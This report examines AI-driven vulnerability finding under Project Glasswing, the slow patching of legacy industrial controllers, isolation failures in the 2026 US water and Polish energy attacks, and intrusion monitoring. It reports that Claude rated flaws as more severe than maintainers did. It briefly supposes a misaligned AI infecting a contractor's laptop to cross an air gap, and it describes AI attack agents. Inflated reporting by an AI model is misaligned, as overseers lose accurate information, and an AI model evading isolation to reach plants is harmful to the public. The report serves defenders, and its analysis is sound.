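AI repairs are much faster when one organisation controls every step. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explains that these businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla likewise fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, which most users receive as an automatic update. The owner of an old controller is usually in charge of only the last step,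 installing the patch.

### Who had access to Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they can secure important software. The first group of about 50 was mainly large technology and finance companies. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) quotes an unnamed person familiar with the discussions, who said those deciding on access "weren't thinking in those terms" about operational technology (OT).

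In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and hardware. It didn't name them, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. The industrial security company Dragos has since announced that it joined. Dragos says that most AI tools for finding vulnerabilities were built for and tested on ordinary IT systems, and that OT software stays in service much longer.

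Two large industrial suppliers, Rockwell Automation and Hitachi, joined a separate Anthropic programme for critical infrastructure in October (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). The other nine companies were mostly consultancies and security firms. Rockwell's involvement matters because it can change its own firmware, and Iranian-backed hackers disrupted its equipment at American sites that spring. No medical device maker is on either programme's public list, though some could be among the unnamed healthcare and hardware organisations.

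When Anthropic announced the new programme, it wrote that "critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix."

### How many flaws have been fixed

The most recent figures come from a public dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software:

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
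| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the reported vulnerabilities and less than 2% of the possible ones. The gap between possible vulnerabilities and fixes is growing. About two months earlier, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 possible vulnerabilities and 421 fixes. Over those two months, the models found nearly 12,000 more possible vulnerabilities, and maintainers fixed another 208.

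The main limit is human labour. Outside firms reproduce each flaw and assess its severity before writing a report, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches, though others prefer to receive everything at once. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, so some are probably false alarms.

The security writer Bruce Schneier is suspicious of the figures, arguing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details. Garrity, of the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's own records were inconsistent. The dashboard showed 421 fixes, but the detailed ledger showed only 202, fewer than the 245 findings Anthropic had withdrawn.

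Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious the flaws are. Of the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest. Most of the reviewed findings are probably real, since outside firms confirmed 94% of them, but Anthropic hired those firms, and they sometimes confirm bugs that a maintainer sees no need to fix.

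The figure of 629 is also too optimistic for legacy systems because it counts fixes that maintainers have released, whether or not anyone has installed them. One of these fixes was for a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. As with Ripple20, the fix still has to pass through each device maker.

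The dashboard doesn't cover the partners' own products. In May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, but gave no total for how many they had fixed.

### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test how well a model can build exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

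Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data.

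Epoch AI's review concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages over earlier models in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The second advantage is compatible with Garrity's figures comparing Claude with human maintainers, because a model can judge severity better than its predecessors and still rate too many flaws as serious.

### How a published fix can help attackers

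An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to see which part the maker corrected, and therefore where to look for the flaw in devices that still run the old version.

AI has probably made this more dangerous. In two of the newer benchmarks that Epoch AI used, a model receives a description of a known vulnerability and has to build an exploit for it, much as an attacker does after a patch comes out. These tests use browsers, the Linux operating system and other ordinary software, so they don't show how well a model would do against an unusual controller. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, owners would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

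To give users time to install patches, researchers by convention publish a vulnerability's details 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. That is long enough for an office computer, but a plant that shuts down once a year and tests patches for three months takes nine months on average to install one. Details published 45 days after the patch will have been public for about seven and a half months by then.

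Keeping fixes secret would probably be worse, because everyone who could have patched would stay exposed. Attackers may also find the same flaws independently. Garrity counted 18 vulnerabilities that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, which shows that separate searches sometimes find the same flaw. A better approach, as with old routers, is to name the affected unsupported models when the patch comes out, so that owners can at least filter the traffic to them.

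### Giving defenders a head start

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a "differential access" programme, in which the developer gives defenders a powerful model before others can use it. Supporters argue that restrictions can't keep such a model's abilities from attackers for ever, because attackers can use open models, steal a restricted one or develop their own. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, defenders go without it while some attackers gain similar abilities.

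How widely to share a model depends on how dangerous it is. Developers can offer a low-risk model to everyone and encourage defenders to adopt it. For a riskier model, they can check users' identities and monitor their activity. They might limit the most dangerous models to a few trusted organisations. Supporters of this approach would give priority to defenders whose work protects many others, such as the maintainers of widely used software. This seems right, since one fix to a shared library can protect millions of users, provided they install it.

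The hardest cases are organisations that society depends on but that can't make good use of new tools. A small water company may have no security staff and no list of its equipment. Supporters of differential access suggest paying for tools designed for such organisations, or having outside specialists use the model on their behalf. A government could also keep the most dangerous model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences.

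AI companies have begun to offer some of this help:

- Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes subsidised access for water systems, electricity providers and local governments.
- StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes credits worth as much as $100,000 each for smaller public bodies, such as local and tribal governments.
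- Anthropic's October programme works through security companies, some of which already specialise in industrial systems.

The October programme looks the most promising for old equipment, because a water company that receives credits still needs someone who knows how to use them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that organisations need to think about where to start once they have access. An AI model could help a water company find forgotten connections and weak settings, but the company usually doesn't have the source code for its controllers, so the manufacturer is much better placed to produce a patch.

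The head start may also be too short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. If a manufacturer had released a patch on the first day of that period, a plant that shuts down once a year and tests patches for three months would have a 25% chance of installing it within six months and a 75% chance within twelve. Most patches would come later, so the real chances are lower.

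### Repairing old software without its maker

AI could help more if it could repair devices whose makers have gone out of business or refuse to patch them. Most firmware reaches the owner as machine code, the numeric instructions a processor runs. A decompiler can turn this code back into something like source code, but without the original names and comments. An AI model can then suggest what each part does and identify old versions of known libraries.

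Finding vulnerabilities could be useful even if nobody repairs them. For example, if an analysis showed that a hospital's infusion pumps contained a vulnerable network library that nobody had listed, the hospital could protect or replace those pumps first.

An engineer or a model could repair the device by changing a few instructions in its machine code. The change has to fit in the available memory and must not slow a controller that works to tight deadlines. A device that checks for the maker's signature will reject firmware altered by anyone else. Without that check, the owner can install the repair, but an attacker with the same access can also install malicious firmware.

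AI could also translate an old program into a memory-safe language, which prevents errors such as writing data past the end of the space reserved for it. Such errors make up most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic has made public so far. Translation wouldn't add a missing password check, though, or make an old protocol verify who sent a command. It would remove more flaws than a small patch, but because it replaces the whole program, a safety controller or medical device would then need far more testing and approval.

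The US defence research agency DARPA funded the Assured Micropatching programme, which aimed to make small repairs to old machine code without disturbing the rest of the program. Its TRACTOR programme aims to translate code from C, a language in which memory errors are common, into the safer language Rust.

The best-known results come from a two-year DARPA competition in which teams built AI systems to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source code used in critical infrastructure. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. This is strong evidence that AI can do the first steps of a repair without human help. But the systems had the source code, and nobody had to install the patches on a running machine.

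There is much less evidence that defensive AI helps old devices. Anthropic lists rebuilding legacy code as a use for Mythos Preview but gives no results. No plant or hospital appears to have run a public trial of installing an AI-written repair in equipment that its maker no longer supported.

### Will AI favour defenders in the long run?

Anthropic hopes that Glasswing will help create "a permanent advantage for defenders". This is plausible for modern software. Developers have the source code and can search it for flaws before release, while attackers have to wait for the finished product. Each fix can also protect every user. As AI finds and removes existing flaws, attackers may have to work harder to find each new one.

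But this depends on fixes reaching the software people use. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A browser that updates itself can receive a fix within days, but many old devices wait most of a year or never get one. AI could therefore give defenders the advantage in most software while attackers keep it in old equipment.

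Defensive AI will help some legacy systems. A manufacturer that still supports a fifteen-year-old controller can use it to write patches it couldn't previously afford, and a plant can install several of them during one shutdown. AI helps least where the manufacturer no longer exists or the flaw is in the hardware or the protocol.

New equipment will also be unpatchable if buyers don't check that it can accept firmware updates securely. A controller that a plant buys in 2026 may have far fewer flaws than older models because AI checked its code. But without secure updates, any flaw that AI missed will stay in the controller until the plant replaces it, perhaps in 2041.

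## Does isolating legacy systems work?

Isolation protects a legacy system from attackers who have no other way to reach it, but owners often don't know about every connection. The best evidence is for removing controllers from the public internet, because attackers hit more than 100 exposed American water systems in July 2026. The evidence for segmentation, one-way gateways and virtual patching is mostly expert advice and reports of individual incidents.

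### Four ways to isolate a controller

Suppose a waterworks has an old pump controller that carries out any command it receives, and its maker has gone out of business. The waterworks can isolate it in four ways.

Removing the controller from the internet means that nobody outside can send it a message directly. An engineer working from home first connects to a gateway, a computer that checks who the engineer is and passes the connection on. The waterworks assumes that the gateway is secure and that the controller has no other connection.

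**Segmentation** divides the network so that only approved machines can reach one another. Lee points out that this suits operational technology (OT) because an industrial device often communicates with only a few others. If the waterworks has 200 other machines on its network and the controller needs to communicate with three of them, segmentation blocks the other 197. An intruder who took over one of the 200 at random would then have a 1.5% chance of being able to command the pump, compared with 100% before. The real chance is higher because intruders look for the approved machines. Segmentation therefore depends on the waterworks keeping those three machines secure.

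**A one-way gateway**, or data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. It may have a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the office side, so no signal can return. Managers in the office can see the water level but can't change it. Many network protocols require a reply to each message, so the gateway also needs software on both sides to make up for the missing replies. A diode is suitable only if nobody outside needs to send anything in. Polish grid operators, for example, monitor and control wind farms remotely, and an outward-only diode would block their commands.

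**Virtual patching** filters known exploits out of the traffic to a device. Lee recommends a firewall that compares the contents of each message with an up-to-date list of attacks. The defense works only if someone has already identified the attack and it looks different from normal traffic.

| Measure | Can it protect a device with an unknown flaw? | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the internet | Yes, against outsiders | A forgotten connection or a compromised gateway |
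| Segmentation | Yes, against machines that aren't approved | An intruder on an approved machine, or in control of the firewall |
| Data diode | Yes, against attacks over that connection | A second connection, or a file that someone carries in |
| Virtual patching | Usually not | A new exploit, or a harmful command that looks normal |

A firewall can do somewhat better than the last row suggests if it allows only a short list of commands. It might let the office read the water level but block every attempt to change a setting, including new kinds of attack. But engineers sometimes have to change settings. When the protocol has no authentication, an engineer's command to stop the pump looks the same as an intruder's, so a firewall can tell them apart only by where they came from.

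Virtual patching has a large advantage over real patching because the waterworks can usually add a firewall rule without stopping the pump or asking the controller's maker. AI may help security companies write those rules faster, but it also helps attackers find flaws that no rule covers yet. This is a reason to combine virtual patching with segmentation, as Lee advises.

### How strong the evidence is

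The best test would be to isolate some plants at random, leave similar plants as they were, and count the break-ins. But if 1% of plants suffered a break-in each year and isolation halved that, researchers would need about 4,700 plants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would also have to leave thousands of plants less protected than they could be.

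Researchers have used controlled experiments to answer narrower questions. In 2016 Frank Li and colleagues published an experiment in which they notified thousands of organisations about exposed industrial systems and other security problems, and left a comparison group unwarned. Detailed messages sent directly to a network's registered contacts led more organisations to fix the problem, but most of those contacted took no action. The experiment is good evidence about warnings, but it didn't measure how much safer a plant becomes after its owner disconnects a controller.

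Censys's before-and-after counts of exposed fuel station systems and Unitronics controllers also measure only how far owners reduced their exposure, not whether those owners then suffered fewer attacks.

Incident reports are better evidence about causes. If attackers came in through an open connection, closing it would have stopped that attack, though they might have found another way in. But incident reports are biased towards failures, because a waterworks whose gateway blocks attackers usually has nothing to report.

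Lee's recommendations are expert advice without test results. The reasoning behind segmentation is sound, since a machine that can't reach a controller can't send it commands. Virtual patching is harder to judge by reasoning alone, because its value depends on how many real attacks the firewall detects and how often it mistakenly blocks legitimate commands.

### The 2026 intrusions at water utilities

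Reports of attacks on American water utilities began to reach the FBI on 27 July 2026. Within a week or so, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported possible intrusions in a dozen states, with no widespread disruption to water supplies. State officials said attackers had targeted more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026).

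CISA later counted more than 100 affected systems across the country. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that most were programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and that many connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall or gateway in between. Many of these systems were therefore not isolated in the first place.

The attacks did less harm to utilities whose controllers only monitored equipment than to those whose controllers operated it. Utilities lost water pressure in some places and had flooding in others, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. At least one organisation also found changes to its control programs at several sites, which could be more dangerous than a lockout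 because staff may not notice them.

Cooper (2026), in *Pro-Russia Hackers Mocked Canada's Slow Hunt for Them, Widened the Attacks*, reports that in the same month an intruder at a small drinking-water plant in Quebec began raising the amount of chlorine. Isolation had failed and the alarms that should have sounded were off, but an automatic shutdown kept the water clean.

### How contractors and temporary links undo isolation

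Many utilities didn't know their controllers were exposed. CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that the attackers were reaching cellular modems installed by operators, vendors or system integrators, and that a utility might have no record of them. It advised even utilities with mature security to check their external connections.

For example, a contractor who maintains a pumping station two hours' drive away might fit a modem so that an engineer can look into a fault from home. After the fault is fixed, the modem stays because it is useful. A few years later, the utility employee who agreed to it has left, and the modem isn't on the network diagram. When the utility scans its own internet addresses for exposed equipment, it misses the modem, because the modem's address belongs to a mobile phone company.

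In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), industrial security specialist Brian Proctor says that most users of exposed PLCs don't know about the exposure because a third-party vendor introduced it. Udinmwen (2026) similarly reports in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* that contractors may have connected most of the hundreds of water controllers now open to the internet. Neither claim comes with a count of how the devices came online.

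One contractor's habits can also affect many customers. The FBI and EPA found that third parties had provided similar network setups to several of the affected utilities, and warned that attackers could succeed repeatedly by looking for the same setup.

Forgotten connections can matter far more than the quality of the official gateway. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of getting through a utility's gateway, and a 5% chance of getting through each of ten forgotten modems. If these chances are independent, the utility has a 41% chance of a break-in each year (1 − 0.99 × 0.95¹⁰). A perfect gateway would only reduce that to 40%, while finding and removing the modems would reduce it to 1%.

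A utility could require contractors to connect through the utility's gateway and open their access only while they are working. This is less convenient for contractors, who may each serve dozens of customers with different gateways. The utility also has to write the requirement into its contracts and check that nobody has fitted a modem anyway.

### Stuxnet and the limits of air gaps

An air-gapped system has no network connection to anything outside it. The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It had sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. Someone most likely carried it in on a USB drive, perhaps without knowing. The program then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

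The plant's air gap blocked network traffic, but the engineers there, like those at any other plant, needed to load new programs onto the controllers, so people had to carry files in. Stuxnet also used several Windows flaws unknown to Microsoft, so a filter that recognised only known exploits would have missed them.

Stuxnet's makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, had far more money than most attackers and knew far more about their target. The case shows that a determined government can cross an air gap, but it is weak evidence that ordinary criminals can. A misaligned AI couldn't carry a USB drive into a plant, though it might be able to infect a contractor's laptop and wait for the contractor to take it inside.

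Carelessness is probably a more common problem than sabotage. Lee writes that staff and contractors looking for shortcuts often breach air gaps. They set up a temporary wireless link to transfer data or fix a fault, and the link becomes semi-permanent. They can also bypass a data diode by adding a second connection beside it, so the plant is no longer isolated even though the diode still works.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites

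On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and on a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers.

The wind and solar farms were partly isolated. Each had a device that was both a firewall and a gateway for remote maintenance, and many had divided their internal networks into segments. But the gateway could be reached from the internet and required only a password, with no second check such as a code from a phone. Some of the devices had also had serious flaws that went unpatched, sometimes for long periods. CERT Polska couldn't determine exactly how the attackers got in, because they had erased the devices' records.

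That device enforced the network segmentation, so the segments gave no protection once the attackers controlled it. Much of the equipment behind it still had its default password. The attackers damaged controllers and cut the grid operators' communication with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

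Some simple precautions did help. The attackers failed to get into operator screens whose passwords differed from the usual one, and those screens survived. Polish grid operators also usually require farms to connect to them through a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to attack the grid operator's network.

The same attackers disrupted a smaller heat and power plant that supplies 50,000 residents. They stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but staff restored the plant quickly and customers kept their heat and electricity. Staff at first blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance there. It took CERT Polska more than three months to work out what had happened.

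CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the attackers reached the plant from a wind farm. Both sites had equipment on a private cellular network managed by a grid operator. The network was separate from the public internet, but any device on it could contact any other. One of the plant's controllers was on the network and still had its original password. The attackers tried and failed to get into the plant's main firewall, but they got in through the cellular network.

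CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use a private cellular network in this way. It surveyed other organisations and found the same configuration to be common in Poland. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds that the configuration is widely used in other countries. CERT Polska advises owners to stop devices on a private network from contacting one another unless they need to, and to trust the network no more than the internet if they can't check how it is set up.

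Nine days before CERT Polska published this, the FBI and EPA had suggested private cellular networks as one way for American utilities to isolate their modems. The two pieces of advice are compatible. A private network hides a controller from anyone scanning the internet, which would probably have stopped many of the July attacks. But a utility that leaves the controller itself unprotected is relying on the security of every other customer on that network.

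### Exposure and patching deadlines in BOD 26-04

In June 2026 CISA made exposure one of the tests of how quickly US federal civilian agencies must fix a vulnerability. Its order, Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, replaced fixed deadlines with ones based on risk, and CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason, since it may leave less time between a patch and an attack. For each vulnerability, an agency has to answer four questions:

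- Can someone outside the agency's network reach the affected device?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have already exploited?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the device, or only partial control?

The answers give sixteen combinations and five deadlines, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026):

| Deadline | Example |
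|---|---|
| 3 days, and check for a break-in | Attackers already exploit the flaw, and it gives total control |
| 3 days | The device is exposed, and an automated exploit could give total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws that attackers already exploit |
| 60 days | The device isn't exposed, and an automated exploit would give partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

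Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* confirms that an agency's deadline for a security update can become longer if the agency takes the device off the internet. But if attackers already exploit a flaw and it gives them total control, the deadline is three days whether or not the device is exposed. CISA therefore treats isolation as a reason to allow more time for many flaws, but not for the most dangerous ones.

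This seems a sensible way to divide limited staff time. When CISA tried the system at one large agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But results from one agency may not apply to a plant full of old controllers.

The directive is less useful for unpatchable systems. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the directive doesn't address vulnerabilities for which no patch exists, and calls its timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The full deadlines take effect by 7 December 2026. Agencies that would have severe difficulty installing a patch have to contact CISA. CISA's November alert about AI attack frameworks goes a little further, advising any owner who can't patch quickly to consider removing the device or adding a compensating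 control.

### Is exposure what owners control?

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that internet exposure is the only timeline OT owners control. They can't slow attackers down or bring forward the plant's next shutdown, but they can disconnect a controller today. The consultancy therefore advises owners to put their control systems behind a single managed entry point and manage it "as if it's the whole job".

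The argument for isolation is persuasive for a plant that takes nine months to install a patch. Disconnecting the controller can protect it from outsiders within hours, even against flaws that nobody has found yet. The argument gets stronger as AI lets attackers try more organisations.

Besides controlling a system's connections, owners can change its passwords, and in Poland different passwords protected some of the operator screens. But owners can't control connections they don't know about. In September 2026, GAO found that most federal civilian agencies had not met 2023 requirements for their networked OT and similar devices (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). One difficulty is that OT falls between the responsibilities of the agencies' technology chiefs and those of their building managers.

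An industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, wants CISA to issue a separate directive requiring each agency to name someone responsible for OT security. Starks notes that the coalition doesn't claim this would have prevented the water attacks. The directive would apply only to federal agencies, whereas most of the affected controllers belonged to utilities. The coalition hopes private owners would copy it.

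### Flaws in the gateway itself

Isolation also relies on firewalls and gateways, which are edge devices with vulnerabilities of their own. The attackers in the Polish case took control of them at 30 or more sites, and AI is likely to find new flaws in these devices.

Security flaws in a gateway are much easier to fix than those in an old controller. The gateway runs modern software that its maker still supports, and staff can restart it without stopping a pump. A utility with forty unpatchable controllers behind one gateway has one device to patch urgently instead of forty that it can't patch. This is the best argument for isolation, but it holds only if someone patches the gateway. At an unstaffed wind farm or pumping station, that job may be neglected as easily as the controllers were.

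A second barrier reduces the damage if the gateway fails. If attackers have an independent 5% chance of getting through each of two barriers, they have a 0.25% chance of getting through both. If both barriers use the same administrator password, the chance may be close to 5%. At the Polish farms, a single device provided both the perimeter and the internal segmentation. A separate internal firewall with its own password would have given the attackers another obstacle. CISA also recommends giving devices that face the public access only to the internal systems they need.

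Segmentation may be especially useful against AI agents that have already entered a network, because they can try many routes quickly and segmentation reduces the number available. Ampyx Cyber cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, once inside, these agents benefit from unsegmented networks and from accounts with more access than they need.

Isolation offers little protection against an AI agent that a plant has put in charge of its controllers. The agent has to be on the list of approved machines to do its work, so segmentation lets its commands through, and a virtual patch would not flag them as unusual. If the plant only wants advice on saving energy, it could send its readings to the agent through a data diode and have an operator decide which changes to make and enter them by hand. Busy staff may be tempted to connect the agent directly to the controllers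 instead.

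## Can operators detect an intrusion and keep running?

Many operators can't detect an intrusion quickly, and few are sure they could run their plants by hand for more than two days afterwards. Operators can monitor an old controller without changing it, but most industrial networks seem to have little monitoring. Physical limits such as relief valves can prevent some of the worst outcomes even if nobody notices the intruder, though they don't keep the service running.

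### How to monitor a device without changing it

On an office computer, a security program can report suspicious activity from inside the machine. An old pump controller usually has no room for one, so operators have to watch it from outside.

Operators can have a network switch send a copy of every message to a separate monitoring computer. That computer sends nothing to the controller, so it can't knock the controller offline. According to Dragos, it needs software that can interpret industrial protocols, which ordinary IT security tools can't. It misses anything that doesn't pass through the switch, such as a program someone loads from a laptop plugged directly into the controller.

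Traffic on a control network is very repetitive. An operator screen may read the water level every second for years, and perhaps only one workstation loads new programs. Monitoring software can learn this pattern and raise an alarm if another machine sends a command or a new program arrives at three in the morning. But legitimate maintenance can look as unusual as an intrusion, and an intruder who has taken over the real workstation may look normal.

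Operators can also check readings against the physics of the process. For a storage tank with straight sides,

expected rise in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 50 square metres, a pump adds 100 cubic metres of water an hour, and the town uses 60. The level should rise by 80 centimetres an hour. If the level sensor shows no change, at least one reading is wrong or the tank is leaking. An alarm set to sound when the expected and measured levels differ by 10 centimetres would alert the operators within eight minutes. A leak that widened the gap by 2 centimetres an hour would take five hours to trigger the alarm. A lower threshold would catch it sooner but cause more false alarms.

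This check can't distinguish an attack from a broken sensor, but operators need to know about both. It also depends on some readings that the intruder can't alter. During the Stuxnet attack, a check that used only the false readings on the operators' screens would have found nothing wrong.

### Why detectors do better on testbeds

Researchers usually test detectors on testbeds, which are small working models of plants. A widely used dataset comes from a water treatment testbed in Singapore, which ran normally for seven days and then under repeated attack for four. In 2017 Jun Inoue and colleagues trained a neural network on data from the seven normal days and tested it on data from the other four. About 98% of the readings it flagged came from attacks, and it flagged about 68% of all readings taken during attacks.

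The 98% figure depends on how often the researchers attacked. Attacks took up about 12% of the test period, but a real plant may go years without one. The published results imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 0.16% of normal readings. At that rate, a plant that records one set of readings per second would get about 140 false alarms on a day without attacks.

Real plants are also less predictable than testbeds. Equipment wears out, demand changes with the seasons, and contractors replace parts. A detector trained on a week of normal operation may flag all of these changes as suspicious.

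Tests at real sites have found serious weaknesses. Dragos misused the kinds of tools already on the network without triggering an alert in 56% of its penetration tests, and found weakened detection in 88% of its tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack. These tests covered whole organisations rather than a single detector, so the results aren't directly comparable with the testbed figures. Dragos sells monitoring and so benefits from reporting gaps, but an attack that raises no alert is still good evidence of one.

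In SANS's 2026 survey of 696 industrial security professionals, dedicated OT monitoring found 38% of the real incidents that organisations discovered, security tools at the edge of the IT network found 31%, and human operators noticed 20% (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). These figures exclude undetected intrusions, so they don't show what share of all intrusions each method catches. Several of the seven vendors that sponsored the survey sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

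### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a monitoring system examines one million events a day, catches 90% of those that belong to an attack, and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, whatever the number of real attacks:

| Attack events per day | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
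| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking 1,000 takes about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. A small water company may have nobody to do this.

Office networks have a similar problem. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 94.1% of security alerts related to companies' own use of AI were noise.

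Operators can reduce the work by concentrating on the few events that matter most. If a controller receives a new program only ten times a year, someone can phone the engineer each time to confirm the change. The call takes little effort and could catch a serious intrusion, provided the engineer's number doesn't come from the compromised network.

AI can also help sort alarms. Suppose an AI assistant dismisses 99% of the 1,000 false alarms in the second row of the table, but also one of the nine correct ones. Staff then have eighteen alarms to check, eight of which are correct. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a third of organisations are deploying AI or automation to make up for staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies. An assistant can only sort alarms from networks that someone is monitoring, though.

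### How many operators can see their networks

Estimates of how many operators monitor their OT networks vary widely. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* and SecureWorld both report Dragos's estimate that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have monitoring. But Dragos's *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review*, a web page about the same research, says that 30% "have visibility". Dragos found adequate monitoring in 46% of its own assessments, a figure that may be higher because companies that pay for an assessment take security more seriously than most. In the SANS survey, 13% of respondents said they could see every stage of an attack across both IT and OT.

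These figures probably use different definitions, so none is a reliable worldwide estimate, but all suggest that at least half of industrial networks lack adequate monitoring.

Missing records can also make it impossible to investigate an intrusion after someone notices it. Help Net Security describes a May 2025 break-in at an American utility, where attackers stole login details and used them to move through the internal network. Neighbouring networks hadn't kept the necessary records, so investigators couldn't tell whether the attackers had moved towards the control systems. Dragos reports that 82% of organisations have no clear criteria for when an operational problem should lead to a cyber investigation. An operator who sees a pump stop for no obvious reason may therefore just restart it.

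Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before the owner finds or removes them. Dragos puts the average dwell time for ransomware in operational technology (OT) at 42 days in 2025. Organisations with comprehensive visibility detected and contained it in an average of five days.

Monitoring probably explains some of this difference, because staff who learn of an intruder sooner can respond sooner. But organisations that can afford comprehensive monitoring are also likely to have more security staff and better backups. A few very long cases can also raise an average a lot. If nine intrusions last five days each and a tenth lasts 375, the average is 42 days.

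That may help explain why the SANS results look better. Respondents said they had discovered 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from about half in 2025. Detection seems to have become slower, but the 2025 survey had only about half as many respondents, so the change may partly reflect who answered.

### Noisy AI intruders

AI agents can be easier to notice than skilled human attackers. trackr.live's *Countering Adversary AI Agents That Run the Whole Operation* says that agents sometimes invent passwords and keep trying them, or contact computers that no longer exist. A person would usually stop after a couple of failed logins, so dozens of failures on one account within a minute or two make a useful alarm. There is little public data on how common this behaviour is, and trackr.live is a weak source by itself.

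Current AI-driven attacks also use familiar tools, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), so existing methods of detecting those tools should still work.

Failed logins are a less useful warning sign with legacy controllers. A controller that accepts commands without a password can't record a failed login, so they appear only on the more modern computers that an intruder passes through first. An agent that reaches an exposed controller directly may not pass through any of those computers.

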